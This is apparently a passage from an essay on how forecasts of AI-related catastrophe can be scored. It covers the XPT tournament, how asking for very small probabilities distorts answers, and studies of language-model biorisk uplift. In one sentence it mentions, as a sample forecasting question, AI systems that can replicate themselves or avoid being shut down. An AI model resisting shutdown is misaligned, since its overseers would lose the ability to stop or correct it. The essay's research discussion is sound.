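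The camps must give different probabilities on such a question, so that the answer improves one side's score relative to the other's, and the answer must also bear on the long-run risk. Suppose the concerned group gives some finding a 60% chance and the sceptics give it 20%. If the finding appears, the concerned group scores 1.1 nats better than the sceptics, and if it doesn't, the sceptics score 0.7 nats better. Either result would separate the groups far more than survival until 2100, which would put the sceptics ahead by 0.22 nats. But if the sceptics think the finding has little to do with extinction, they can score worse on this question without changing their extinction forecast.

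One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as replicating themselves or avoiding being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Neither group had changed its forecasts much by the end of the project.

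Arithmetic explains part of this. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible finding, weighted by how likely she thinks each finding is. If a sceptic puts existential catastrophe at 0.12% and thinks a finding is 10% likely, that finding can raise her estimate to 1.2% at most. For a finding to raise it to 20%, she would have to think the finding no more than 0.6% likely. A near-term finding that she considers reasonably likely therefore cannot bring her close to the concerned group unless she admits that her original estimate was a mistake.

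The two sides were closer on whether AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI becomes powerful and how bad the result must be to count as a catastrophe. The disagreement about timing can be scored well before 2100, because people who expect AI to advance at different speeds should give different dates for many ordinary milestones.

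The institute has continued this work, and a post it wrote with Avital Morris lists the value of early-warning indicators among its research topics. A good indicator would have to do better than the near-term questions in the XPT, because accuracy on those questions showed no clear link to beliefs about extinction.

### Asking for very small probabilities

Scoring is pointless if the recorded number isn't what the forecaster believes, and very small probabilities are easily distorted. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the XPT. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. The institute then asked again, this time giving examples of very unlikely events and requesting odds of the form "1 in n". The median fell by a factor of about a million.

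Commenters on the XPT results have suggested that people usually see percentages between 1 and 99, so those who think extinction is extremely unlikely write down 1% or 2%, the smallest numbers that come naturally. Odds as low as one in a million are more familiar because people see them in lotteries.

The examples may also have pulled the answers down. Someone who has just read about a one-in-300,000 chance of an asteroid strike may pick a number of about that size because they have no better one. The new version changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects. Two groups would answer in odds and two in percentages, and one group in each pair would see examples.

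The experiment also doesn't show which answer was better. Researchers could test this by asking about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning, and scoring the answers in each format. Even then, a respondent who answers 5% or one in 30 million depending on the wording may have no settled belief about the risk.

AI researchers and superforecasters are more used to numbers, so their answers may shift less. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher probabilities, so their estimates are unlikely to fall a millionfold after they see a few examples. But even a tenfold shift would be larger than the gap between the forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts. Surveys of such forecasts should at least let people answer in odds and show them the equivalent percentage.

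### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts about particular dangers have begun to produce results because some steps that might lead to disaster can be observed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain levels of performance.

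In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models could, among other things, match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test.

Both experts and superforecasters expected that match to be years away, but AI had already achieved it by the time the institute published the study. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post on the test, reports that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The model beat 94% of the virologists. These comparisons are with individuals, and matching a top team is harder.

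This is the clearest case so far of a scored forecast that feeds directly into an estimate of catastrophe risk. An expert who expected the match in the 2030s would have placed the higher risk in that decade too. Once AI reached that level, her own answers implied a yearly risk closer to 1.5%, at least as far as this ability mattered. Her risk forecast could therefore have been too low even if her reasoning about epidemics was sound.

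The result doesn't show that the annual risk is 1.5%. Even if it were, it would take about 1,040 independent years to separate a forecast of 1.5% from one of 0.3% by two standard errors under the log score.

In August 2025 a group called Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about its randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's performance in the laboratory. The institute asked forecasters to predict the results. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models helped less than forecasters had expected.

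The two results are consistent if AI improved faster on a written test than at helping people with practical work. Anyone who had raised a catastrophe forecast after the first result had a reason to lower it a little after the second. One test and one trial are too few to show that superforecasters are better than specialists at this kind of question, especially since both groups were wrong about the test.

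The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. In the XPT, estimates had barely converged after months of argument, so shared evidence may do more than debate to bring estimates together. However, some of the convergence may have come from forecasters copying the group, and a narrower range of estimates can still exclude the true risk.

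The forecasters also predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found that language models made people five times as successful. Another trial can show whether the models help that much, but checking whether the risk then doubles would require counting outbreaks over many years.
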